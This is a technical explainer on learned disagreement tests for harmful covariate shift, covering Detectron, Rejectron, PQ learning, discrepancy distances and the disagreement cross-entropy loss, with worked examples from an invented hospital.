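# Learned disagreement tests for harmful covariate shift

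## Why is it not enough to detect that the inputs have changed?

A learned disagreement test is a statistical procedure for deciding whether a trained classifier is still reliable on the inputs it now receives, when the correct answers for those inputs are unknown. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam for an email. Developers fit it to examples whose correct class, or label, they know, and then count its errors on other labeled examples that they held back. The resulting error rate is a good estimate of later performance only while new inputs resemble the old ones. Once the classifier is in use, operators often cannot repeat the count because the new inputs have no labels. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced a disagreement test for this situation,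 called Detectron.

### Labels that come late or never

In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, using records from general internal medicine. Nobody knows the label on the day of the prediction, and two weeks is a short wait by the standards of the field. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives delays of several days for most card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and possibly years for clinical predictions.

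Some labels never arrive. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that if a doctor intervenes after seeing a high-risk prediction and the patient survives, nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. Ethics and regulation usually forbid hospitals from leaving some high-risk patients untreated for comparison.

An alarm that depends on labels cannot react before they arrive. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a simulated classifier predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment, and an alarm goes off once its precision (the share of its positive predictions that prove correct) falls more than 5% below the starting level. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the model began to degrade. With labels a month late, it never went off, though the simulation ran for only 20 steps and the month took up 18 of them.

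*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) distinguishes monitoring after the labels arrive from monitoring before the predictions reach anyone. At the earlier stage, operators have the new inputs and the model's predictions on them but cannot compute accuracy directly. The obvious check is to compare the new inputs with the old ones.

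### Kinds of shift

Developers train a model f on inputs from a source distribution P, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. Once deployed, f receives inputs from a target distribution Q. If P and Q differ but the relation between inputs and correct labels stays the same, the change is a covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input feature). For example, a hospital undergoes covariate shift if it begins to admit older patients but each patient's risk is still what it was for similar patients before. Concept shift is a change in the correct label for a given input, as when a new drug saves patients who would previously have died with the same admission charts. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running predictive models inside hospital records, adds label shift, a change in how common each class is.

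Ginsberg and colleagues consider only covariate shift because operators can't identify any other kind without labels. If the new drug changes patients' outcomes but not their charts, operators cannot detect the change from the charts. Restricting the problem to covariate shift assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same, which is often doubtful. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, observe that an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift describes this combination of changes.

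They also argue that operators should sort shifts by the damage they do. A harmful shift raises the deployed model's error rate, and a benign shift does not. In practice some slack is necessary. Podkopaev and Ramdas write R_S(f) and R_T(f) for the model's expected loss on source and target, where the loss may simply count errors, and call for a warning when

R_T(f) > R_S(f) + ε,

with ε a tolerance that the operator picks in advance. Ginsberg and colleagues use a different definition of harm, which rests on disagreement between models and does not mention the error rate of f.

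Benign shifts are common. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) noted in *Failing Loudly* that distributions shift constantly in practice, often with little effect on performance. The mortality data of Nguyen and colleagues contain both benign and harmful shifts. Performance hardly fell when they trained on admissions from before 2018 and tested on each later half-year, but it fell clearly when they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and mixed in growing numbers of patients from other age groups. An alarm in the first case takes up staff time, may set off needless retraining, and makes people ignore the next alarm.

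### How a hypothesis test works

The methods discussed here are all hypothesis tests. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives the example of someone who suspects that a coin favors heads, tosses it 100 times and gets 60 heads. The null hypothesis is the default explanation, here that the coin is fair. The test statistic is the number computed from the data, here the count of heads. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 0.028, the probability that a fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses.

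Before tossing the coin, the experimenter chooses a significance level, say 5%. After the tosses, they reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that level, which for 100 tosses means 59 or more heads. A fair coin gives that result about 4.4% of the time, so the test's false positive rate, the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the coin is fair, is about 4.4%.

Power is the probability that the test detects a real effect, and it depends on how large the effect is. If the coin actually lands heads 60% of the time, it reaches 59 heads in about 62% of experiments, so the power against this coin is 0.62. If the experimenter also wanted to catch a bias toward tails, the 5% would have to cover both ends, the threshold would rise to 61 heads, and the power would drop to the 0.46 that Ginsberg calculates.

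Power also depends on the amount of data. With ten tosses, the test rejects at the 5% level only if at least nine land heads, which happens less than 5% of the time with the biased coin. The test will almost always fail to reject whether or not the coin is fair, so failing to reject is almost no evidence of fairness. Monitoring has the same problem because operators want a warning after a few dozen patients rather than a few thousand.

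An ordinary two-sample test checks the null hypothesis that two sets of data come from the same distribution, P = Q. It computes a statistic that measures how far apart the sets are, and raises an alarm when the difference is larger than chance would explain at the chosen significance level. The hypothesis doesn't involve f, and in the simplest versions neither does the statistic.

### Two shifts in an invented hospital

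Suppose a hospital records two features for each patient, body temperature and hour of arrival. Suppose also that patients die if and only if their temperature is above 39.5 °C or below 35 °C, and that the hour is unrelated to both temperature and survival. The deployed model predicts death only above 39.5 °C, so its error rate is the share of patients below 35 °C, which is 2% in the source data.

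The target could differ in one of two ways. In the night shift, the share of patients who arrive between midnight and 8 a.m. rises from 30% to 70%, and temperatures stay the same. In the cold shift, arrival times stay the same, but 6% of patients move from ordinary temperatures to below 35 °C. Both are covariate shifts because temperature still determines the outcome in the same way.

The operator has 50 new patients and a large archive of old ones, and runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the two features. The test compares the share of old patients below a given value with the share of new patients below it, and its statistic is the largest gap across all values. To keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, the operator tests each feature at 2.5%. With 50 new patients, the test then flags a shift when the gap reaches roughly 20 percentage points.

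| | Source | Night shift | Cold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals before 8 a.m. | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Patients below 35 °C | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Error rate of the model | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Largest true gap in one feature | none | 40 points | 6 points |
| Two-sample test on 50 patients | rarely fires | almost always fires | rarely fires |

The alarm goes off when a feature that the model ignores changes, but when the model's error rate quadruples, the alarm goes off little more often than if nothing had changed. With a thousand new patients, the same test would usually detect the cold shift, but by then the model would have made about 80 mistakes where the operator expected 20. The larger sample would also make alarms about the ignored feature more common, because even smaller changes in arrival times would trigger them.

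The example is an instance of a general identity. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove that the loss of accuracy depends only on what happens in the region where the model is wrong. Let r be the number of times as common an input is in the target as in the source, and let w be 1 where f errs and 0 elsewhere. Then

error on Q − error on P = average over P of (r − 1) · w.

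In the cold shift, r is 4 on the 2% of source inputs where the model errs, so the error rate rises by 0.02 × (4 − 1) = 0.06. In the night shift, r is above 1 for night arrivals and below 1 for the rest, but the two effects cancel among the misclassified patients, so the error rate stays the same. Where f is right, w is zero, so changes in r there don't affect the error rate, but a two-sample test responds to changes in r everywhere. The same paper sketches two shifts of equal size, one that moves inputs into the region where the model errs and one that moves them out of it. The second shift makes the model more accurate.

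A shift can be harmless even when it affects features that the model uses. In an example from Podkopaev and Ramdas, inputs are first spread evenly over a square and later concentrate toward one corner, while the curve that separates the two classes stays the same. The label depends on both features, and both shift, but a model that has learned the curve well still works.

Tests for changed inputs also raise false alarms on real data. Ginsberg trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits and then blacked out a 5 × 5 pixel patch in each corner of the test images. Accuracy fell from 98.48% to 98.09%, but a two-sample test that compared only the average brightness of ten old and ten new images detected the change 98% of the time. (Even this loss of 0.4 points would count as harmful if the tolerance were zero, which is a good reason to set it higher.) The 2026 paper reports results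 for a more elaborate two-sample test, with a learned measure of distance, on seven benign shifts in which accuracy fell by at most 4.8 points. The test raised an alarm essentially every time on five of them, including a dataset of incomes on which the model's accuracy had risen by 9 points.

Clean real-world examples of the opposite fault are harder to find. Ginsberg and colleagues describe heart-disease records in which nine features, plotted one at a time, look much alike in the source hospitals (Cleveland and Hungary) and the target hospitals (Switzerland and Long Beach). Yet a neural network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, falls from 0.85 to 0.42. Such plots don't show changes in how the features combine, so a formal test might well detect this shift. The AUC is also worse than chance, which suggests that the link between features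 and disease may differ between the hospitals. If so, part of this is concept shift. The case does show that a modest-looking change in the inputs can accompany a collapse in performance.

### The idea of a disagreement test

A test for harm therefore has to involve the model and work without labels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton suggested finding the new inputs that look least like the old ones and having someone label those, which helps only when a labeler is available. A disagreement test replaces the labeler with a second classifier, trained to do as well as f on the old data while contradicting f on as many new inputs as it can. If it can contradict f on hardly any of them, the old data still determine the answers there. If it can contradict f on many, two models that do equally well on the old data give opposite answers on those inputs, and the old data can no longer settle which is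 right. A flexible classifier will manage to contradict f somewhere in any small set of inputs, so the operator compares how often it does so with how often the same procedure produces contradictions on fresh source data.

In the invented hospital, the second model can predict death below 35 °C without losing accuracy on the old records. It would lose accuracy by predicting death for night arrivals at ordinary temperatures, because the archive holds many of them and they survived. If the second model contradicts f on exactly the cold patients, a sample of 50 patients will contain on average one contradiction in the source, one after the night shift, and four after the cold shift. A test that raises an alarm at four or more contradictions has a false positive rate below 2% both in the source and under the night shift, and it detects the cold shift 57% of the time. These figures are optimistic,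 because a real second model has to identify the cold patients from the same 50 records. A contradiction also does not prove that f is wrong. If the cold patients had survived, f would have been right about them, but a second model could still have contradicted it with almost no loss of accuracy on the old records, because the archive contains so few such patients.

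## Where does the idea come from, and what does learning theory guarantee?

Disagreement tests grew out of the older question of how to measure the distance between two distributions so that only relevant differences count. The usual measure, total variation, takes the largest difference in probability between P and Q over all possible sets of inputs. Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke (2004), in *Detecting Change in Data Streams*, objected that this is too sensitive. Two distributions can be far apart in total variation because they assign different probabilities to numbers whose ninth decimal is a 5, a difference with no practical importance. For real-valued features, there is also no fixed number of samples that is enough to distinguish every pair of distributions that are far apart in total variation.

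### Distances limited to what a model class can express

Kifer and colleagues proposed to fix a family of sets in advance and ignore all others. The A-distance is

d_A(P, Q) = 2 × the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over the sets A in the family.

With a single feature and the sets "below x" for every x, this is twice the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap. The number of samples needed depends on how rich the family is, usually measured by its VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the family can split in every possible way.

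Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, built the family from a class of classifiers, taking for each classifier the region where it outputs 1. Computing the distance then amounts to training a domain classifier, which guesses whether an input came from the source or the target. For samples of equal size,

d = 2(1 − 2 × smallest domain-classifier error).

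The distance ranges from 0, when the domain classifier does no better than guessing (an error of 50%), to 2, when it separates the domains perfectly. Their example was a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and applied to biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, the distance was 1.796 (an error of about 5%). Compressing the features to line up words that play similar roles in both kinds of text reduced the distance to 0.211 (an error of about 45%), and the labeling error on the abstracts fell from 25.3% to 21.6%. Random compression reduced the distance almost as much, to 0.223, but raised the labeling error to 56.1% because it also destroyed the information that the labels depend on. These distances are approximations, since even approximating the error of the best linear domain classifier is NP-hard, meaning that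 no efficient method is known or expected.

The A-distance doesn't separate harmful from benign shifts. In the invented hospital, using the family of thresholds on either feature, the night shift moves 40% of patients across a threshold and has a distance of 0.8, while the cold shift quadruples the error rate but has a distance of 0.12.

It can also miss a shift altogether. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, describe a case with four points in a plane, where every classifier is a line through the origin. The source consists of a point u and its opposite −u, and the target adds a second pair, v and −v. Any such line separates the two points in each pair, so no domain classifier beats guessing and the distance is 0. Yet a line that classifies u and −u correctly can be wrong on both v and −v, which make up half of the target.

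The four-point case is also a counterexample to the bound that Ben-David and colleagues stated. Their bound is that the target error is at most the source error plus d plus λ, where λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in the class achieves. All three terms are 0 in this case (leaving out a sampling term that vanishes with enough data), but the target error can be 50%. The proof compares how often two classifiers disagree on each distribution, but the region where two linear classifiers disagree is not one side of any line, so d does not account for it.

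Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, define a distance directly in terms of disagreement. Call the disagreement rate of two classifiers on the target minus their disagreement rate on the source their disagreement discrepancy. The discrepancy distance is its largest absolute value over all pairs in the class:

disc(P, Q) = max over c, c′ of |Pr_Q[c ≠ c′] − Pr_P[c ≠ c′]|.

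In the four-point case it is 1/2. If the true rule f* belongs to the class, an error of f is the same thing as a disagreement between f and f*, so

error on Q − error on P = Pr_Q[f ≠ f*] − Pr_P[f ≠ f*] ≤ disc(P, Q).

If the true rule lies outside the class, the bound of Mansour and colleagues has two more terms: the error of the best classifier on the target, and how much that classifier differs from the best classifier on the source. Measuring these terms requires target labels. Unlabeled samples are enough to estimate the discrepancy distance itself if the class is not too complex.

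This measure still uses the pair of classifiers in the class with the largest disagreement discrepancy, however inaccurate they are. For example, a classifier that predicts death for every night arrival and one that predicts survival for everyone have a disagreement discrepancy of 40 points under the shift in night arrivals, although the first is clearly wrong on the old records. A test for harm should consider only classifiers that do well on the source data.

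### PQ learning and Rejectron

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, consider only such classifiers. They were not trying to raise an alarm about a whole dataset. They wanted a selective classifier, one that may refuse to answer on some inputs, and they wanted guarantees for any target whatsoever. Their definition, PQ learning, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ

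rejection rate on P + error rate on Q ≤ ε,

where only answered inputs count as errors. Either half is trivial alone, because a classifier that rejects everything makes no errors. Limiting rejections on the source looks odd, since the operator cares about the target, but if the target is entirely unlike the source then rejecting all of it may be right. The rejection rate on Q exceeds the one on P by at most the total variation distance (here scaled to run from 0 to 1), so a selective classifier with few rejections on P also rejects little of a target that closely resembles it.

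Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes n labeled source examples and n unlabeled target inputs:

1. Train f to make as few errors as possible on the source examples.
2. Among all classifiers in the class, find the c with the highest score, which is the share of target inputs that are not yet rejected and on which c contradicts f, minus (n + 1) times the share of source examples on which c contradicts f.
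3. If the score is at most ε, stop and return f together with the regions rejected so far.
4. Otherwise reject every input on which c contradicts f, and go back to step 2.

The weight n + 1 forces the highest-scoring classifier to agree with f on every source example. A single disagreement there lowers the score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than 1, while disagreeing with f on every target input raises it by at most 1. Any classifier that disagrees with f on a source example therefore scores below 0, which is f's own score. Each round that doesn't end the search removes more than a fraction ε of the target inputs, so there are at most 1/ε such rounds.

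Step 2 sounds like a search through the whole class, but Goldwasser and colleagues reduce it to one ordinary training run. They copy each source example n + 1 times with the label that f gives it, add each remaining target input once with the opposite of f's label, and ask for the classifier with the fewest errors on this artificial dataset. It has at most n² + 2n examples. (Ginsberg and colleagues give n² + n, which is the figure for n copies.)

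The guarantee holds for binary labels without noise, a true rule inside the model class, and a perfect optimizer, one that always finds the classifier with the fewest errors. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron's error rate on Q is at most 2ε* and its rejection rate on P at most ε*, where

ε* = √(8v ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

The error rate is bounded because f* is one of the candidates in step 2. There is no noise, so f and f* both fit the source examples perfectly and agree on all of them. If f were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining target inputs, f* would score above ε and the algorithm could not have stopped. The bound on rejections holds because the rejected region contains none of the n source examples, and a region of limited complexity that misses all of them is probably rare in the source.

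The first half of this argument is the theoretical case for disagreement tests. If even the classifier that disagrees most with f rarely disagrees with it, then f makes few mistakes. Frequent disagreement does not imply that f makes many mistakes, because the other classifier may be the one that is wrong.

The guarantee is weak for small samples. Linear classifiers on nine features have a VC dimension of 10. With n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, ε* is about 0.10, so the guarantee allows errors on 20% of the target and rejections on 10% of the source. With n = 1,000, the bound on the error rate exceeds 100%. Better analysis could improve the constants but not the rate, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can bring rejections plus errors below a constant times √(v/n). Without a shift, the error falls faster, like v/n up to logarithms. Label noise weakens the guarantee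 further. If the best classifier has error rate η on both distributions, the achievable guarantee is of order √η, so 1% noise can mean errors and rejections of around 10%.

### How hard is it to find the most contradictory classifier?

The perfect optimizer is a strong assumption, because opposite labels on the target inputs act as noise in training, and finding the best classifier under arbitrary noise (agnostic learning) is believed to be hard even for simple classes. Kalai and Kanade show that a weaker optimizer is enough for PQ learning. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first separates the inputs that f labels 0 from those it labels 1. In the 0 slice, it labels the target inputs 1, keeps the true labels of the source examples, and trains a classifier to predict 1 on as many target inputs as possible but on almost no source example whose label is 0. It rejects the inputs on which the classifier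 predicts 1, repeats, and then does the same in the other slice with the labels swapped. In the four-point case, slicing leaves one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate the two.

PQ learning requires only a learner that tolerates noise on one side, called a reliable learner. Kalai and Kanade also prove the converse, that any PQ learner yields a reliable learner, so the two problems are equally hard up to polynomial factors.

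Two examples suggest that PQ learning is harder than ordinary learning and easier than agnostic learning. A parity rule checks whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1. No efficient method was known for learning parities under noise, and some cryptography depends on there being none. PQ learning them is easy, because the learner rejects every input that is not a linear combination (over bits) of training inputs, and the training labels determine the labels of the rest. A conjunction checks whether all the chosen bits are 1. Conjunctions are easy to learn without a shift, but a PQ learner for them would also learn any "or" of several conjunctions, a problem that had been open since 1984.

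Rejectron may stop because no classifier in the class contradicts f much, whereas a practical test that relies on ordinary training shows only that a particular run found no classifier that does. Comparing with runs on fresh source data helps to control false alarms, but it cannot rule out that a better optimizer would have found many more contradictions on the target.

### Which model classes have a provable test?

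*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a learner that either accepts the target as a whole and outputs a classifier, or rejects it. This single decision is closer to what an operator wants from an alarm. For any target, if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on that target must be at most ε with high probability. If P = Q, the learner must accept with high probability. It need not accept a benign shift, so a learner that rejects every detectable change can satisfy the definition.

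One of their methods does roughly that. It compares the averages of all products of up to k features between source and target, and rejects if any differ noticeably. The hospital's night shift would fail this test because the average arrival time changes. A second method is closer to a disagreement test. For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, the learner locates the boundary precisely, then counts the target inputs in the narrow zone where the remaining candidates disagree. This fails when the boundary is so far from the origin that nearly all source examples have the same label, because they then contain almost no information about its location. In that case, Klivans and colleagues compare averages again to certify that the label stays nearly constant on the target too.

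Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the link to disagreement explicit. Their localized discrepancy fixes the trained classifier f and takes the largest value of

Pr_Q[f ≠ c] − Pr_P[f ≠ c]

over the classifiers c in some neighborhood of f. If the true rule is in the neighborhood, the error rate of f rises by no more than this amount. A small neighborhood makes the test easier, but then training must end up close to the truth. A neighborhood limited to classifiers that nearly match f on the source would exclude the one that predicts death for all night arrivals, since it contradicts f on about 30% of the old records.

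They give three main ways to run such a test efficiently. The first applies when two low-degree polynomials can sandwich each classifier in the class, one never above it and one never below it, with a small average gap on the source. The test compares how f's outputs correlate with products of features in the source and in the target. The second applies to convex regions whose shape depends on only a few directions in the input space. Training can approximately recover those directions, and the test checks that the target inputs are well-behaved along them. The third applies to intersections of linear classifiers and checks only whether too many target inputs lie near f's boundary. Some of their tests also accept many kinds of benign shift, including shifts to targets with several clusters, as long as the inputs are neither too spread out nor too concentrated in thin slices. They also prove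 a hardness result for discrepancy in general.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gave the first efficient results for neural networks, though for predicting numbers rather than classes. The results cover, among others, networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, when the source inputs are bounded and satisfy a condition on their moments. In the table, d is the number of features and ε is the permitted error.

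| Model class | Source inputs | Running time | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Gaussian and similar shapes | polynomial in d/ε | Klivans and colleagues |
| Any linear classifier, no label noise | Gaussian | d^O(log 1/ε) | Klivans and colleagues |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Uniform random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) | Klivans and colleagues |
| Intersections of linear classifiers, no label noise | Gaussian | polynomial in d | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
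| One-hidden-layer sigmoid networks | Bounded, with a moment condition | polynomial | *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* |
| Convex regions | Gaussian | at least 2^Ω(d) | Klivans and colleagues |

The last row is a proof that any such learner for convex regions takes time exponential in the number of features. Ordinary learning of the same class takes time exponential only in roughly the square root of that number.

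Every positive result in the table assumes something about the source. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that some such assumption is necessary. It shows how to turn any learner that accepts or rejects whole targets, and works for every source, into a PQ learner, which decides input by input. Without assumptions on the source, learning with whole-target decisions is therefore no easier than PQ learning, which is hard even for linear classifiers with a clear gap between the two classes. With such assumptions, PQ learning also becomes manageable, and *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a PQ learner for classes that have sandwiching polynomials.

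When labels are noisy, the usual guarantee allows an error proportional to λ, which an operator cannot compute without target labels. Klivans and colleagues prove that the dependence on λ is unavoidable. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a stricter guarantee for this case and shows that achieving it is at least as hard as agnostic learning.

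None of this gives a practical test for an 18-layer image network or for boosted trees trained on patient records, two of the models Ginsberg and colleagues wanted to monitor. They instead started from Rejectron and gave up its guarantee.

### Three obstacles to using Rejectron

Ginsberg and colleagues name three problems that kept Rejectron from practical use. First, it works only for two classes, where contradicting f means giving the other label. With ten classes, there are nine ways to contradict f, and the algorithm has no rule for choosing among them.

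The second problem is the size of the artificial dataset. One experiment uses 302,436 training images of lymph-node tissue, and copying each image that many times would produce about 91 billion images. The method replaces the copies with a weight in the training loss.

The third problem, which they consider the most serious, is overfitting. Rejectron does not control it, and its guarantee requires a class of limited complexity and a large n. A modern neural network can memorize a few dozen inputs. Given 50 new patients from the *source*, it may learn to disagree with f on most of them while still agreeing with f on every training example, so the disagreements would not be evidence of a shift.

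## How is a classifier trained to agree on old data and disagree on new data?

Rejectron searches a whole model class for the classifier that disagrees with f most on the new data while matching it on every source example. Ginsberg and colleagues kept this aim but replaced the search with ordinary training that starts from f and stops early. They call the result a constrained disagreement classifier (CDC).

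### Three conditions

A CDC, written g here, is always relative to a deployed model f, the data that f learned from, and one particular set of unlabeled target inputs. It must meet three conditions:

1. It belongs to the same model class as f and learns from the source data by the same algorithm.
2. It performs about as well as f on source examples that it has not seen.
3. Within these limits, it contradicts f on as many of the target inputs as possible.

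The model class and training algorithm of g have to match those of f because they determine how a model treats inputs unlike its training data. For example, developers of image classifiers often add mirrored copies of their photographs to the training data so that the classifier handles mirrored ones too. If g were trained without those copies, it might easily disagree with f on mirrored photographs, even though f handles them well. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore advise keeping every such addition when training g.

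Performance on unseen examples matters because a large network can memorize its training data. It could label every training example correctly and still behave erratically on other source inputs, in which case its disagreements on the target data would be weak evidence of harmful shift.

### The training loop

For a neural network, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run f on the target inputs and record the class it predicts for each. These predictions are the labels that g should contradict.
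2. Make a copy of f, including its learned weights. This copy is the starting point for g.
3. Measure the accuracy of f on a validation set, which consists of labeled source examples kept out of training.
4. Mix the source examples with the target inputs and divide them into batches. For each batch, adjust g so that it gives more probability to the correct label on source examples and less probability to f's label on target inputs.
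5. After each full pass through the data (an epoch), measure the accuracy of g on the validation set. Stop if it is more than 5 percentage points below that of f, or after ten epochs.

At the start, g is a copy of f, so it is equally accurate and never disagrees with f. Training then makes g disagree with f while reducing its accuracy on the source data as little as possible. Starting from f also takes less time than training a new network. For the largest dataset, the lymph-node images, Ginsberg and colleagues save more time by using a random sample of 50,000 training images in each epoch.

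The source examples keep their true labels, some of which differ from f's predictions unless f fits its training data perfectly. In the invented hospital, the archive contains patients below 35 °C who died although f predicted they would survive. Training g on their records moves it toward predicting death for cold patients, and therefore toward contradicting f, before the target inputs have any influence.

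The tolerance of 5 points is fairly generous. In the hospital, g could wrongly predict death for one in twenty patients with ordinary temperatures and still pass. Among 50 new patients, that is 2.5 contradictions on average, compared with one cold patient in the source and four after the cold shift. These spurious contradictions also appear when the procedure runs on fresh source data, so they don't by themselves cause false alarms, but they make the three extra cold patients harder to notice. The procedure also checks the limit only once per epoch, so the last epoch can overshoot it.

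### How much should a contradiction count?

Training minimizes a loss, a number that is low when the classifier does what the developer wants. Write |P| for the number of source examples and |Q| for the number of target inputs in the sample. The combined loss for g is

L(g) = [sum over source examples of ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · sum over target inputs of ℓ̃(g(x), f(x))] / (|P| + |Q|).

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that g gives to the correct label y. The second loss, ℓ̃, is low when g gives little probability to f's label. The weight λ sets the relative importance of the two losses.

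Ginsberg and colleagues choose λ by counting. Suppose g earns 1 point for each source example it gets right and λ points for each target input on which it contradicts f. Source examples should have priority, so even contradicting f on the entire target sample must earn less than one correct source example. This requires λ|Q| < 1, and they set

λ = 1 / (|Q| + 1).

With 50 target inputs, λ is 1/51, so contradicting f on all of them adds 50/51, or about 0.98 points, which is less than the classifier would lose by giving up a single source example. The weight has the same effect as Rejectron's copies but adds only 50 examples to the original training set.

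A weight of 1/51 on the disagreement term is enough to affect training because f already fits the source examples. Their part of the loss hardly changes when g first moves away from f, and it limits further movement only when g begins to get source examples wrong.

The counting argument does not apply exactly to the training loss, which depends on the logarithm of a probability rather than on whether each input is right or wrong. In a two-class example, f might be 99% sure of its answer on every input. If g lowers that probability to 49% on a target input, the loss there falls from 4.61 to 0.67. Over 50 target inputs, each weighted by 1/51, the total reduction is 3.86. Lowering the probability of the correct class from 99% to 49% on one source example adds 0.70, so 50 contradictions can outweigh five new errors on the source data. Ginsberg and colleagues report that the rule needed no tuning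 in their experiments, but the validation check, rather than the rule, protects source accuracy.

When the target sample is very small, Ginsberg and colleagues put all of it into every batch and fill the rest with source examples. Each target input then counts once per batch instead of once per epoch, so they divide λ by the number of batches in an epoch.

### A loss for contradicting f

With two classes, ℓ̃ can be the ordinary cross-entropy with f's label flipped. With more classes, there is no single label to aim for.

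A simple way to train g to disagree with f is to put a minus sign in front of the ordinary cross-entropy, so that training minimizes the logarithm of the probability g gives to f's class. This loss has no lower limit. Suppose g agrees with f on 49 of 50 target inputs, with 98% confidence, but gives f's class a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ on the last one. The total loss is about −101. A classifier that contradicts f on all 50 inputs, giving f's class 20% each time, has a higher total loss, about −80. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, criticize earlier work for using losses of this kind, which can be arbitrarily low for a classifier that mostly agrees with f.

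Ginsberg and colleagues instead use what they call the disagreement cross-entropy. With K classes, it is

ℓ̃ = −(1 / (K − 1)) · sum of log g_c(x) over all classes c other than f(x),

where g_c(x) is the probability that g gives to class c. This is the cross-entropy between g's prediction and a target that gives f's class nothing and divides the probability equally among the others. Its lowest possible value is log(K − 1), which g reaches when it matches that target exactly. Because of this floor, g cannot lower the total without limit on a single input. With two classes, the formula reduces to flipping the label.

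Suppose there are three classes and f has predicted class 3. The table gives the loss for four predictions that g might make.

| Probabilities for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Does g contradict f? | Disagreement cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | no | 1.41 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | yes | 0.80 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | yes | 2.31 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | no, barely | 1.11 |

Moving from the first prediction to the second lowers the loss and turns agreement into disagreement, as intended. But the losses of the other two are in the wrong order, so a lower loss need not mean more disagreement. A confident prediction of class 1 contradicts f as clearly as possible, yet it has more than twice the loss of a nearly even split in which class 3, f's class, is still the most likely. This is because the confident prediction gives class 2 only 1%, and the loss is high whenever *any* class other than f's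 gets very little probability.

The effect grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, a classifier that gives 98% to one class other than the one f predicts, and spreads the rest evenly, has a loss of 5.43. A nearly even split has a loss of about 2.30, regardless of which class is slightly more probable.

Ginsberg and colleagues prove the weaker property that the lowest loss any contradiction can reach, log(K − 1), is below the lowest any agreement can reach, log K. With three classes these are 0.69 and 1.10, but with ten they are 2.20 and 2.30, so the best contradiction has only a slightly lower loss than the best agreement. The loss is designed to encourage an even spread of probability over the other classes, and one version of Detectron uses this spread by measuring how undecided the classifiers are.

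Some models, such as random forests, don't learn by gradually lowering a smooth loss. For these, Ginsberg and colleagues add K − 1 copies of each target input to the training data, one for each label except the one f predicts, and give each copy a weight of 1/(K − 1). With five classes, 50 target inputs become 200 rows, each with a weight of 1/4 that is also multiplied by λ. If the algorithm minimizes cross-entropy, the weighted loss on each input's copies, before multiplying by λ, equals the disagreement cross-entropy. With two classes, each input appears once, with the opposite label to f's prediction.

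### The loss can be at its minimum while disagreement is not at its maximum

Besides putting some single predictions in the wrong order, the disagreement cross-entropy can produce a classifier that doesn't contradict f as much as it should, even when the combined loss is minimized over all the data. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that this can happen whenever there are more than two classes. They show that the loss is not Bayes consistent, meaning that even with unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier, minimizing the loss does not always maximize the true objective. That objective is the disagreement discrepancy, with the disagreement rate on the target multiplied by a weight.

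The copies used for random forests show the reason. With five classes, each target input has four copies, each with a different label. If g predicts one of those labels, it matches one copy and misses three, so a contradiction counts for only a quarter of the input's weight.

Suppose a group of inputs is so similar that g treats them all alike, and f is right about the source examples among them. The source examples have a total weight of 0.8, and the target inputs have a total weight of 1. g should contradict f here, because it would gain 1 in disagreement on the target inputs and lose only 0.8 in agreement on the source examples. But the prediction that minimizes the combined loss gives f's class a probability of 0.8/1.8, or 44%, and each of the other four classes 14%. f's class is still the most probable, so g agrees with f. g contradicts f only when the target inputs outweigh the source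 examples by more than K − 1 to 1, which is four to one in this example. With two classes, the threshold is one to one, as it should be.

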